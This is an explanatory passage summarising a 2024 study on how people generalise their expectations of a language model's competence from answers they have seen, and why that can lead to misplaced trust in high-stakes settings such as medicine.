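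People also have to decide how far to generalise from the answers they have seen. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about one question after learning whether someone or something had answered another correctly. People generalised in systematic ways, and the researchers could partly predict which other questions people would expect an answerer to get right.

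The researchers then compared these expectations with what language models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them. People who see a capable model succeed may trust it with other tasks, including some at which it fails. For example, a doctor who sees a model diagnose a difficult case of preeclampsia might assume that it can also calculate a drug dose, because a colleague who could make that diagnosis could almost certainly calculate the dose.

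Newer models may fail in surprising places less often. But that doesn't necessarily make people's expectations more accurate, since users of a model that nearly always succeeds have few chances to learn where it fails. The study also looked at what people infer from answers to different questions, so it didn't test whether seeing the same answer twenty times would make them expect success elsewhere.
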